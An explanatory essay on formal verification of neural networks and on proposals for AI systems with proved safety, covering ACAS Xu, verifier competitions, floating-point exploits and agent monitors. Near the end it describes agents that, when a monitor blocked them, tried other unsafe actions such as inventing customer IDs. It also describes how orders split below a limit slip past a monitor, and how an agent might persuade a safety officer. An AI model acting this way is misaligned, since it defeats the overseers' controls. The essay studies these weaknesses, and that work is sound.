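ReLU(z) = max(0, z),

which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. A typical property has the form of a Hoare triple: if the inputs are in certain ranges, then the outputs satisfy certain inequalities.

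### Advice for avoiding a collision

ACAS Xu is a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. It gives one of five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", meaning the aircraft can stay on course, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its developers calculated the best advice for each situation in advance, weighing the risk of collision against unnecessary alerts, and stored the results in a table. The table needed more than 2 gigabytes of memory, which was a concern for certified aircraft hardware, so they trained 45 small neural networks to imitate it, which needed less than 3 megabytes in total.

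Each network has 300 ReLU nodes in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and the two speeds. Its five outputs are scores for the five pieces of advice, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. Each of the 45 networks handles a different combination of the previous advice and the time left until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in height.

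ACAS Xu is an easier case than recognising birds, because the table shows what the networks should do. But the table has a finite number of entries, and the networks also give advice for all the situations between them. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, which could not rule out bad advice between the tested points.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, tried to rule out such answers by proof. Previous tools could handle networks with about 10 to 20 hidden nodes. Reluplex, their new tool, checked ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks, including these:

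| Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | Proved for 41 networks; no answer in time for 4 | 110 hours |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network; false for 35 | 23 hours |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, in one of two kinds of encounter, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 networks in each kind | 11 hours |
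| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | Proved for the 1 network tested | 5 hours |
| If the aircraft are far apart in height, the advice is never a strong turn | No answer in time for the 1 network tested | – |
| If they are far apart in height and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | False for the 1 network tested | 11 hours |

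The two false properties failed for different reasons. The counterexample to the last one showed a real fault in the network, whose output differed from the table. Simulations had already revealed this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The property that failed for 35 networks was itself wrong. The networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, so after advising a turn they may give "clear of conflict" the worst score even when the intruder is far away. The researchers later decided that this behavior was acceptable.

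The ten properties do not include a guarantee that the aircraft will not collide. Proving that would also require a model of how both aircraft move when they follow the advice. Katz and colleagues left this for later work and cited other researchers who had analysed the table version of a related system this way.

### Splitting cases and bounding values

A network with two ReLU nodes is enough to show how such proofs work. Let the input x be any number between −1 and 1, and let the output be

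y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The aim is to prove that y is never more than 1. The simplest method calculates a range for each node and adds the ranges. ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) are each between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too weak, because the method doesn't account for both nodes depending on the same x. They can't both output 1, since x would have to be 1 and −1 at once.

Splitting on the sign of x solves the problem. If x is 0 or more, the first node outputs x and the second outputs 0, so y = x. If x is negative, the first node outputs 0 and the second outputs −x, so y = −x. In both cases y is at most 1, which completes the proof.

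Each node either passes its input on or outputs 0, so n nodes have up to 2^n combinations. Within each combination the network is a linear formula, which is easy to check. The difficulty is the number of combinations, which can reach about 2 × 10^90 for the 300 nodes of an ACAS Xu network.

Many combinations are impossible, as in the small example, but no known method avoids the growth for every network. Katz and colleagues proved this kind of verification NP-complete by showing that a network can encode a SAT problem, the kind that Howe and King's Prolog program solves. If q1, q2 and q3 are each 0 or 1, then

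1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3)

is 1 if at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise, exactly like a clause of a logical formula. A verifier that was fast on all networks would therefore also be fast on all SAT problems, and most researchers believe that no such method exists.

Reluplex delays splitting as long as possible. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving systems of linear inequalities. It starts with values that may break some of the rules, including the rule that a node's output equals the ReLU of its input, and repairs them one at a time. It splits on a node only after repairing it five times. Splitting on about 10 percent of the nodes was often enough. In a test on eight simple properties, Reluplex solved each one within 93 seconds. The best of five general-purpose solvers solved three, with a limit of four hours per property.

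Newer verifiers avoid more splits by using sloping lines as bounds instead of fixed numbers. When z is between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the straight line that joins its values at the two ends, which is (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both nodes of the example gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1.

The lines preserve the connection that the simple ranges lost, so the two x terms cancel and the proof needs no split. Any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound. The verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts these slopes to make the final bound as tight as it can.

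In larger networks the lines are often too loose. The verifier then splits on one node, calculates tighter bounds for each half, and continues only with the halves where the property is still unproved. The bounds can also show that a node needs no split. If x were between 0.2 and 1, for instance, the first node would always output x and the second would always output 0. When the range of inputs is small, many nodes need no split, so small ranges are much easier to verify than large ones.

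### The 2026 competition

Since 2020, researchers have compared these tools in a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN came first among 13 tools. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track tasks, or about 94 percent, by proving the property or finding a counterexample. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

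Three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu tasks within a limit of 116 seconds per task. The tasks include the property about strong turns that Reluplex could not decide. α,β-CROWN needed only about two seconds for many of the tasks. Some of this improvement comes from faster hardware, since α,β-CROWN runs its calculations on a graphics processor.

The results for other networks vary a good deal:

| Network | Parameters | Property | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
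|---|---|---|---|
| Controller for a small drone | 275 | The controller keeps the drone stable | 80 of 80 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Rewording a sentence does not change its class | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Very small changes to a picture do not change its class | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 picture classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | The same | 160 of 200 |
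| VGGNet16, a picture classifier | 138 million | Small changes to chosen pixels do not change the class | 18 of 18 |

The perfect result on VGGNet16, the largest network in the competition, is less impressive than the network's size suggests, because there were only 18 tasks and some allowed changes to just one pixel. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller but were much harder to verify, because they use more complicated operations than ReLU. Their designers had already made them unusually shallow and narrow to make verification feasible.

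Language models are also transformers. Many companies do not publish the size of their models, but Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. That is roughly 7,000 times as many as VGGNet16 and 13 million times as many as the larger vision transformer.

The proofs about the sentence classifiers do not cover a language model. A separate model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the verifiers examine only the small network that classifies those numbers. To represent rewordings, the researchers generated some examples and drew the smallest box around the resulting numbers, so a rewording that nobody generated may fall outside it.

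### Wrong verdicts

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but people have to trust the tool when it reports that a property holds. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect, which could include a missing counterexample. Most of the incorrect answers came from a last-minute bug in one tool, but even α,β-CROWN gave one incorrect answer.

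The tool ACT reported that all 200 properties of the vision transformers held, 77 more than α,β-CROWN could prove. This does not show that ACT is better, because a program that always answered "proved" would have got the same score. The test's designers had removed nearly all the cases with counterexamples, and they warn that it may therefore fail to expose unsound tools. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other tests, so its result here needs independent confirmation.

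Lean has a small proof kernel to remove this kind of doubt, but most network verifiers have nothing comparable. Ladner and colleagues describe a longer-term goal of requiring tools to support each report that a property holds with a proof that a separate program could check.

### Rounding errors

Even if a verifier has no bugs, what it proves may not hold when the network runs. Verifiers usually treat a network as a formula over the real numbers, but computers run it in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after each operation. In the common 32-bit format, the next number after 2^24 (16,777,216) is 2^24 + 2, so a computer that adds 1 to 2^24 rounds the result back to 2^24.

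Consider the network

y = ReLU(x + 2^24) − 2^24

for x between 0 and 1. In real arithmetic y always equals x, so it is easy to prove that y is at least 0.5 whenever x is. On a 32-bit computer y is always 0. The proof is correct and the program still breaks the property, as with the overflow in binary search.

From the start, Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. Katz and colleagues regularly measured the accumulated rounding error and corrected it when it grew too large, but they acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness.

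Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that the problem occurs in practice. For an already trained network, they found inputs that violated robustness claims made by a complete verifier, which always reaches a verdict given enough time. They also built networks that made a different verifier give wrong results. A year later, Dániel Zombori and colleagues used rounding to hide a backdoor in a network, so that a complete verifier would accept it even though an attacker could control it.

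Rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up ensures that the verifier's range contains the result exact arithmetic would give. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) proved in *No Soundness in the Real World* that this repair is not enough, because the deployed network may give a different result, depending on the precision of its numbers and the order of its operations.

In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 2^24, 1 and −2^24 from left to right gives 0, but adding the two large numbers first gives 1. In 64-bit arithmetic, both orders give 1. A network can use the result of such a sum as a switch, so that it behaves well under the verifier's arithmetic and badly on the machine where people use it. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect such differences, and all the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. The order of addition may even vary from one run to the next.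 A verifier could try to allow for every possible order, but Szász and colleagues argue that this takes far more computation.

Networks with such switches do not arise by accident, so this attack matters mainly to people who receive a network from somebody they don't trust. Jia and Rinard's first result is more worrying for everyone else, because it did not require a specially built network. It concerns errors on inputs where the property only just holds, and a verifier could guard against many of them by requiring a safety margin.

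The competition's organisers face the same borderline cases. In 2026 they judged every counterexample using one fixed version of the software that runs the networks. If a counterexample met the output conditions only to within 0.0001, the tool that reported it still got its points, but the organisers did not use it to penalise tools that had reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that no rule of this kind can settle such cases for every implementation.

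### Robustness and correctness

Many of the competition's properties concern robustness. A network is locally robust at an input x, for a distance δ, if changing each number in x by at most δ never changes the label the network gives. Katz and colleagues tested one ACAS Xu network for this at five inputs. At one input, they found that the network's advice could change within a distance of 0.05 and proved that it could not within 0.025. At another, proving robustness took 6 seconds for a distance of 0.01 and about four hours for 0.1.

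Robustness is a popular property to verify because specifying it does not require a definition of, say, a bird. It requires only that two photographs get the same label, whatever the label is, if they differ by less than a person can see. Robustness therefore does not guarantee correctness, since a network that labels every photograph "bird" is perfectly robust.

A useful network also cannot be robust everywhere. Suppose a network were locally robust at every possible picture, for some fixed δ. A picture of a bird could then be turned into a picture of a park through a series of changes, each no larger than δ, without the label ever changing. The same would be true of any two pictures, so the network would have to give every picture the same label. ACAS Xu likewise has to change its advice at some distance from the intruder. Researchers can therefore require local robustness only around chosen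 inputs, and their proofs do not cover the network's behaviour elsewhere.

If people have labelled the chosen inputs, a verifier can also check that the network's answers match the labels. One of the competition's networks sorts small photographs into ten classes and got 83.5 percent of the test photographs right. α,β-CROWN could prove that the network's answer stayed right for 66.0 percent of the test photographs if each colour value could change by up to 2/255 of its range. This measure is useful, but it covers only those 10,000 photographs, not new ones.

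The permitted changes are also often much smaller than those a network will meet in use. One test uses movements of a robot's camera, which are more realistic than arbitrary changes to pixels, but one of the distances tested is a hundredth of a millimetre.

Another approach is to use a second network as the specification. In one test, a network generates a picture of a vehicle at a requested distance, and another estimates the distance from the picture. The verifiers try to prove that the estimate is close to the requested distance. Joshua Turner's objection that verification only shows that two programs agree applies fully here, because both networks learned from examples and nobody has proved that either one measures distance correctly.

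The drone controller test is closer to a real requirement, since engineers want controllers to be stable. However, the proof relies on a description of how the drone moves, and the researchers used a small network they had trained to approximate that motion. The proof therefore applies to the real drone only as far as the approximation is accurate.

### Proofs about small transformers

A complete specification does exist for a few tasks. Jason Gross and colleagues studied small transformers trained to output the largest of K numbers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They wanted to prove a lower bound on accuracy, meaning the share of all possible inputs for which the model gives the right answer.

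Running the model on every input is one valid proof. Four numbers from 0 to 63 give 64^4, or 16,777,216, inputs, which is manageable, but each additional number multiplies the total by 64. The researchers looked for shorter proofs based on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's parameters produce its behaviour. Roughly, such a model gives most weight to the largest number and copies it to the output. A proof can use this explanation to put an upper bound on how much weight the smaller numbers can receive and how much they can change the answer, without trying every combination.

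*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method. Researchers turn an explanation of a model into a program that takes the model's parameters and calculates a guaranteed lower bound on its accuracy. The bound is valid even if the explanation is wrong, but it will then be too low to be useful. Gross and colleagues found that better explanations tended to give shorter proofs, and that the tightness of the bound could measure how faithful an explanation was.

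This result is much stronger than local robustness, because it compares the model with the right answer on every input. But the models had a single layer and lacked several parts of an ordinary transformer. Even with these models, Gross and colleagues had serious difficulty, because the parameters never match the explanation exactly and the small differences have no pattern that a proof could use. They therefore had to assume that each difference does as much harm as possible, and these worst cases add up. Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers could estimate the typical effect instead, but the result would no longer be a guarantee.

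*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends a different method to GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. The researchers aim to show that the model's choice of the next token (a word or part of a word) stays the same when the numbers representing the text change slightly. Because the calculation is approximate, they multiply its error estimate by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, they certified 54 percent of 50 samples for changes of up to 0.002, but tests showed some certificates were wrong. With a factor of 2, they found no wrong certificates in 450 checks on GPT-2 and a smaller model, but the share they could certify fell to 40 percent.

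The researchers' evidence for the factor of 2 is that tests stopped finding errors, so these certificates depend partly on testing and are weaker than a proof. The changes are also probably too small to turn one word into another, so a certificate would not cover even a slight rewording of the text.

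## Proposals for AI systems with proved safety

Proofs about neural networks cover small networks, or small changes to a few chosen inputs. Some researchers want to go much further and prove that an AI system more capable than people will not cause a catastrophe.

### Two proposals

The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2023) argued in *Provably Safe Systems* that proof is the only dependable way to control a highly intelligent AI system, because even such a system cannot do something provably impossible. In their plan, an AI system comes with a proof that it meets stated requirements, such as never escaping its operators' control and never inventing a biological weapon. The hardware checks the proof and refuses to run a program without one, so someone who copies the system cannot simply remove the requirements.

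They applied this to a scenario in which a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus, has a laboratory make it and releases it from drones. Under their plan, computer chips would run only certified AI programs, and neither the DNA synthesis machine nor the drones would operate without a proof of safety.

David Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, described a family of approaches with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. This proposal is more flexible than Tegmark and Omohundro's. The specification may limit the probability of harm instead of forbidding harm altogether, and the paper ranks verifiers by the strength of their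 guarantees, starting with those that give no quantitative guarantee.

### An agent that orders chemicals

Suppose an AI agent orders chemicals for a university laboratory, and the university wants to be sure that the agent's orders will not lead to anyone being poisoned by gas.

The world model would have to describe what the supplier sends in response to an order, what is already in the storeroom, which gases these substances can produce together, who can enter the room and what those people might do. For some of this, such as mistakes in delivery, past records may provide probabilities. For the rest, such as a visitor's intentions, nobody knows the probabilities, so the model has to allow for a range of them. Let W be the set of all the probability models that the builders cannot rule out. The safety specification could then be:

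For every model w in W, the probability that the agent's orders lead to a gas poisoning within a year is at most one in a million.

The verifier would have to prove this for everything the agent might do, or check each order before it goes out.

A much simpler specification is that the agent never orders anything on a list of banned substances. A short program can check this with almost no world model. But the agent could meet this specification and still cause a poisoning, because bleach and ammonia produce toxic gas when mixed and a university is unlikely to ban either. The world model has to contain more as the specification gets closer to what the university wants.

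### Does anyone have the rules?

In 2024 Andrew Dickson published a detailed criticism of both proposals. His first objection, which resembles Fetzer's argument about physical machines, is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and nobody has a complete set of rules for the physical world. His example was the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal tool to search for design errors in a computer system that helped it land. The resulting guarantee did not cover defective transistors or the landing as a whole. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cited an analysis that attributes only about 20 percent of the risk to software.

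Omohundro replied that physicists do have complete laws for everything in ordinary life, namely the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity. Other participants disputed this. Even if it is true, it helps little, because nobody can calculate what a virus will do to a patient from the equations for particles.

He had a better reply, which was that a proof does not have to simulate anything. A weight of mass m on an ideal spring of stiffness k has the energy

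E = ½mv² + ½kx²,

where v is its speed and x its distance from the resting position. The energy stays constant and ½mv² is never negative, so x can never exceed √(2E/k). This holds for all time, and nobody has to calculate where the weight is at any moment. Engineers can often choose designs that have simple limits like this one. They cannot choose how human bodies work, and another critic doubted that a neural network the size of a brain would have any such limit. Omohundro agreed that the behaviour of intelligent systems is hard to predict in detail, but thought that people could still constrain it.

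Omohundro also gave the example of bridges, which engineers build by established rules and many of which have stood for centuries. He argued that a proof assistant could check that a design follows the rules, so nobody would have to trust the designer. A critic answered that the rules work because the people who use them want the bridge to stand, and that someone who wanted it to fall could search for a design that satisfies every rule and still collapses.

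Omohundro accepted that current engineering practice would probably not withstand a powerful adversary, and said that proofs would have to cover everything an adversary of a specified kind could do. This is a serious difficulty for both proposals, since they are mainly meant to protect people from capable adversaries, who will look for places where the model is wrong. Omohundro's own example was Rowhammer, an attack in which a program reads certain memory cells so often that bits in neighbouring cells flip. A proof that assumes memory keeps its contents does not protect against this.

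Formal methods have had some success with physical systems. In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues published a verification of ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. Their model includes the movement of the aircraft, but it assumes that the aircraft respond correctly to the advice and that nothing breaks.

### Does anyone have the data?

Dickson next objected that even perfect rules are useless without data about the current state of the world. He argued that predicting precisely whether a new virus would harm people requires simulating the virus and a human body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Google's map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, took up 1.4 petabytes, and people had checked only a few hundred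 of its roughly 50,000 cells for errors.

A safety proof might not need the full simulation that these figures rule out. Omohundro agreed that nobody can reliably tell which DNA sequences are dangerous, and proposed that synthesis machines make only sequences that carry a digital signature from an official body. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check. The proof would then be about how the machine checks signatures, which involves no biology.

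This design is sensible and answers the objection about data, but it gives up much of what the 2023 paper promised. The proof would show that the machine makes only approved DNA, not that the DNA is harmless. If the officials approved a dangerous sequence by mistake, the machine would make it and the proof would still be valid.

### Is this the machine in the proof?

Dalrymple and colleagues expected that organisations that barely trust each other could all check the same proof. Dickson objected that a buyer who checks a proof about a synthesis machine still does not know whether the physical machine matches the one in the proof, since it might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door. To check the machine, the buyer would need its full design and might have to take it apart, which would create new security risks. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet cannot make such an inspection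 at all. Dickson concluded that such proofs would require continuous physical inspections, which AI companies were unlikely to accept.

Omohundro's answer was tamper-resistant hardware, similar to the Secure Enclave in Apple's devices, that erases its secret keys if it detects interference. This hardware can also sign a statement identifying the program it is running. Anthropic's FlashProve has since provided another partial answer to the chatbot example, since it can prove cryptographically that a particular model generated a particular reply.

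These methods reduce the number of things a user has to inspect, but the user still has to trust that the manufacturer built the chip as designed and that its sensors detect every kind of tampering. Both are claims about physical objects. No hardware can guarantee that people, such as the visitor to the storeroom, will behave as the world model assumes. Dickson was therefore right that checking these guarantees would take more than minimal trust, though it might not require taking every machine apart.

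### Could AI fill the gaps?

Tegmark and Omohundro hoped AI would write most of the proofs. Dickson accepted that AI would help with proving, but thought it would not supply the missing models and specifications until it was too powerful to control. Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems as well as people with doctorates by 2026.

Work in 2026 partly supports both of them. AI agents wrote millions of lines of proof about Signal's code and other software, which is the kind of progress Omohundro expected. But experts still had to review every specification for Signal, and none of the projects needed a model of biology or human behaviour.

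Omohundro also claimed that if a system has a safety property, Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees that a formal proof of it exists. The theorem guarantees a proof only for statements that are true in every mathematical structure that satisfies the axioms, and a fact about one particular system may not be true in all of them. For example, if the axioms of set theory are consistent, a program that searches for a contradiction in them will never find one, but the axioms cannot prove this. Ordinary programs rarely cause this problem, so it matters little for the practical proposal, but it means that a system without a safety proof is not necessarily unsafe.

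### Proofs about the model's behaviour

The proposals combine three targets for proof: the AI model's behaviour, individual outputs that somebody can check, and the ordinary software around the model.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has taken up the goal of proved safety for AI systems in a programme called Safeguarded AI. Dalrymple's plan for the programme aims to prove an upper limit on the probability of harm, without having to prove that harm is impossible. Dickson rightly replied that even a 1 percent chance of producing a dangerous virus would be unacceptable, but a proof could in principle establish a much lower limit.

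The probabilities in the world model are harder to obtain. If a system runs n times under the same conditions without failing, statisticians can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing at that confidence level that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure. Engineers can collect such data for a machine part but not for pandemics, and an adversary would change the conditions that the estimate assumes.

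In April 2025 more than 100 participants from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. Tegmark helped to write the resulting document and Dalrymple contributed to it. Both had supported the idea behind *Provably Safe Systems*. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Singapore Consensus*, hope that AI systems could one day have risk limits like those for jet engines and nuclear reactors. But they also acknowledge that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how the most advanced systems behave.

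One route that Song and colleagues describe is to extract some of what a neural network has learned, rewrite it as ordinary code and verify that code, without proving anything about the network itself. They compare this to a physicist who can write a program for steering a rocket but cannot write down how they recognise their own mother. The method would therefore leave out anything the network has learned that cannot be rewritten as code.

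### Proofs about individual outputs

People can check what a model produces even if nobody can prove that it always behaves well. Omohundro proposed asking an untrusted AI system for a solution together with a proof that the solution meets a precise specification. If the proof passed a trusted checker, the AI's aims would not matter. The proofs that AI agents wrote in 2026 already work this way.

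In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) claims that such checking has a limit that no increase in computing power can overcome. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string of bits x is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A million zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because they have no pattern that would let a much shorter program print them.

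In Hasan's paper, x contains an AI system's input, its output and the policy it should follow, and P(x) means that the output complies with the policy. The theorem is that for any sound proof system there is a limit beyond which, for every larger n, the system cannot prove the statement

P(x) and K(x) > n

for any x at all.

To prove this, suppose the system could prove such a statement for n = 1,000,000. Someone could then write a program that goes through all possible proofs in order, stops at the first one that proves a statement of this form, and prints the x in it. Say this program is 10,000 bits long. Since it prints x, K(x) is at most 10,000. But the system has proved that K(x) is more than 1,000,000, so it has proved a false statement, which a sound system cannot do. A larger n makes the program only slightly longer, so the same argument works for every n above some limit.

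The theorem is correct, and closely follows a result that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. But it does not support Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all the compliant outputs above a given complexity. The theorem prevents the system from proving that x is complex, but the verifier only has to prove P(x). Suppose P(x) means that the first bit of x is 0. The verifier can read that bit and certify every compliant x, however complex the rest is. More generally, if a program can decide whether an output complies, the steps of its calculation can serve as a proof.

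Some policies have compliant cases that a given proof system cannot certify. One example is the policy that any program the AI writes must never crash on any input. This follows from the halting theorem of 1936, not from complexity. As a remedy, Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each output. This is good advice, but it would not avoid the supposed limit, because Hasan's definition of a verifier already allows a separate proof for each case.

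### Checking what an agent does

An agent's actions are also outputs, and a program can check each one before it takes effect. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies related to specifying, checking and enforcing safety rules for agents based on language models. It found no method that was at once sound, complete, able to handle large tasks, faithful to what people meant and compatible with getting the work done.

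The proposals identify specification as the main bottleneck. In one test, language models translated English task descriptions into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. GPT-4o (2024) wrote valid PDDL in 96.1 percent of cases but expressed the right meaning in only 24.8 percent. A verifier would not detect that a translation had the wrong meaning. The best specially trained model expressed the right meaning in 34.2 percent of cases, and newer models may do better.

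Checking a plan in advance works if the possible steps are fixed. The tool AgentProof checked 18 agent workflows and found that 55 percent broke a rule about human approval. It can check a workflow with up to 5,000 steps and branches in less than a second. But most agents decide what to do as they go, so there is no complete plan to check.

The alternative is a monitor that checks each action just before the agent takes it. However, a series of permitted actions can add up to something forbidden. If a monitor rejects any order above 1 kilogram, the laboratory's agent can still place ten orders for 900 grams. A monitor that keeps a running total would catch this, but only if somebody had thought to specify a limit on the total.

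In one study of customer-service tasks, a monitor blocked up to 94 percent of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of the tasks both safely and correctly. When blocked, they tried other unsafe actions, such as inventing customer identification numbers. The agents ran on two fairly small models, which may partly explain the low completion rate. Another system, Agent-C, blocks forbidden actions and also makes the model choose a permitted one instead. With GPT-5 on retail and airline tasks, it raised rule compliance from 83.7 to 100 percent, and the agent also completed slightly more of its work.

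Dantas and colleagues gave seven of the field's nine main claims the lowest certainty rating, which means the true figures are likely to differ substantially from those reported. The seven include the translation results, the customer-service results and the claim of 100 percent compliance.

### Proofs about the software around the model

Proof has gone furthest with the third target, the software around a model, because it is ordinary software. The laboratory could run its agent on a verified kernel such as seL4, isolated from everything except a small program that forwards orders. The developers could prove that this program forwards only orders that the safety officer has signed. None of these proofs would require knowledge of the neural network or chemistry.

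For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 industry leaders, government officials and other experts, who ranked formal verification of security properties ninth among the top priorities for AI security. The aim is to make specific dangerous actions provably impossible, such as an AI system sending data out without permission. Some of the paper's authors disclose that they work for companies that could profit from its recommendations.

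Critics pressed Omohundro on whether anyone could prove that a system like a human brain would always act safely. He replied that he wanted to protect software, hardware and communications from attacks by AI, and to use verified hardware to limit an AI system's access to computing power and its ability to copy itself. One critic responded that this would be useful but only a partial solution, because a hostile AI system could build its own equipment somewhere else.

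The laboratory's safeguards would have similar gaps. The seL4 crash of 2026 happened because one of the proof's assumptions was false, and an agent that looks for false assumptions might find another. Or it might find it easier to persuade the safety officer to sign a dangerous order, which the verified software would then forward as specified.
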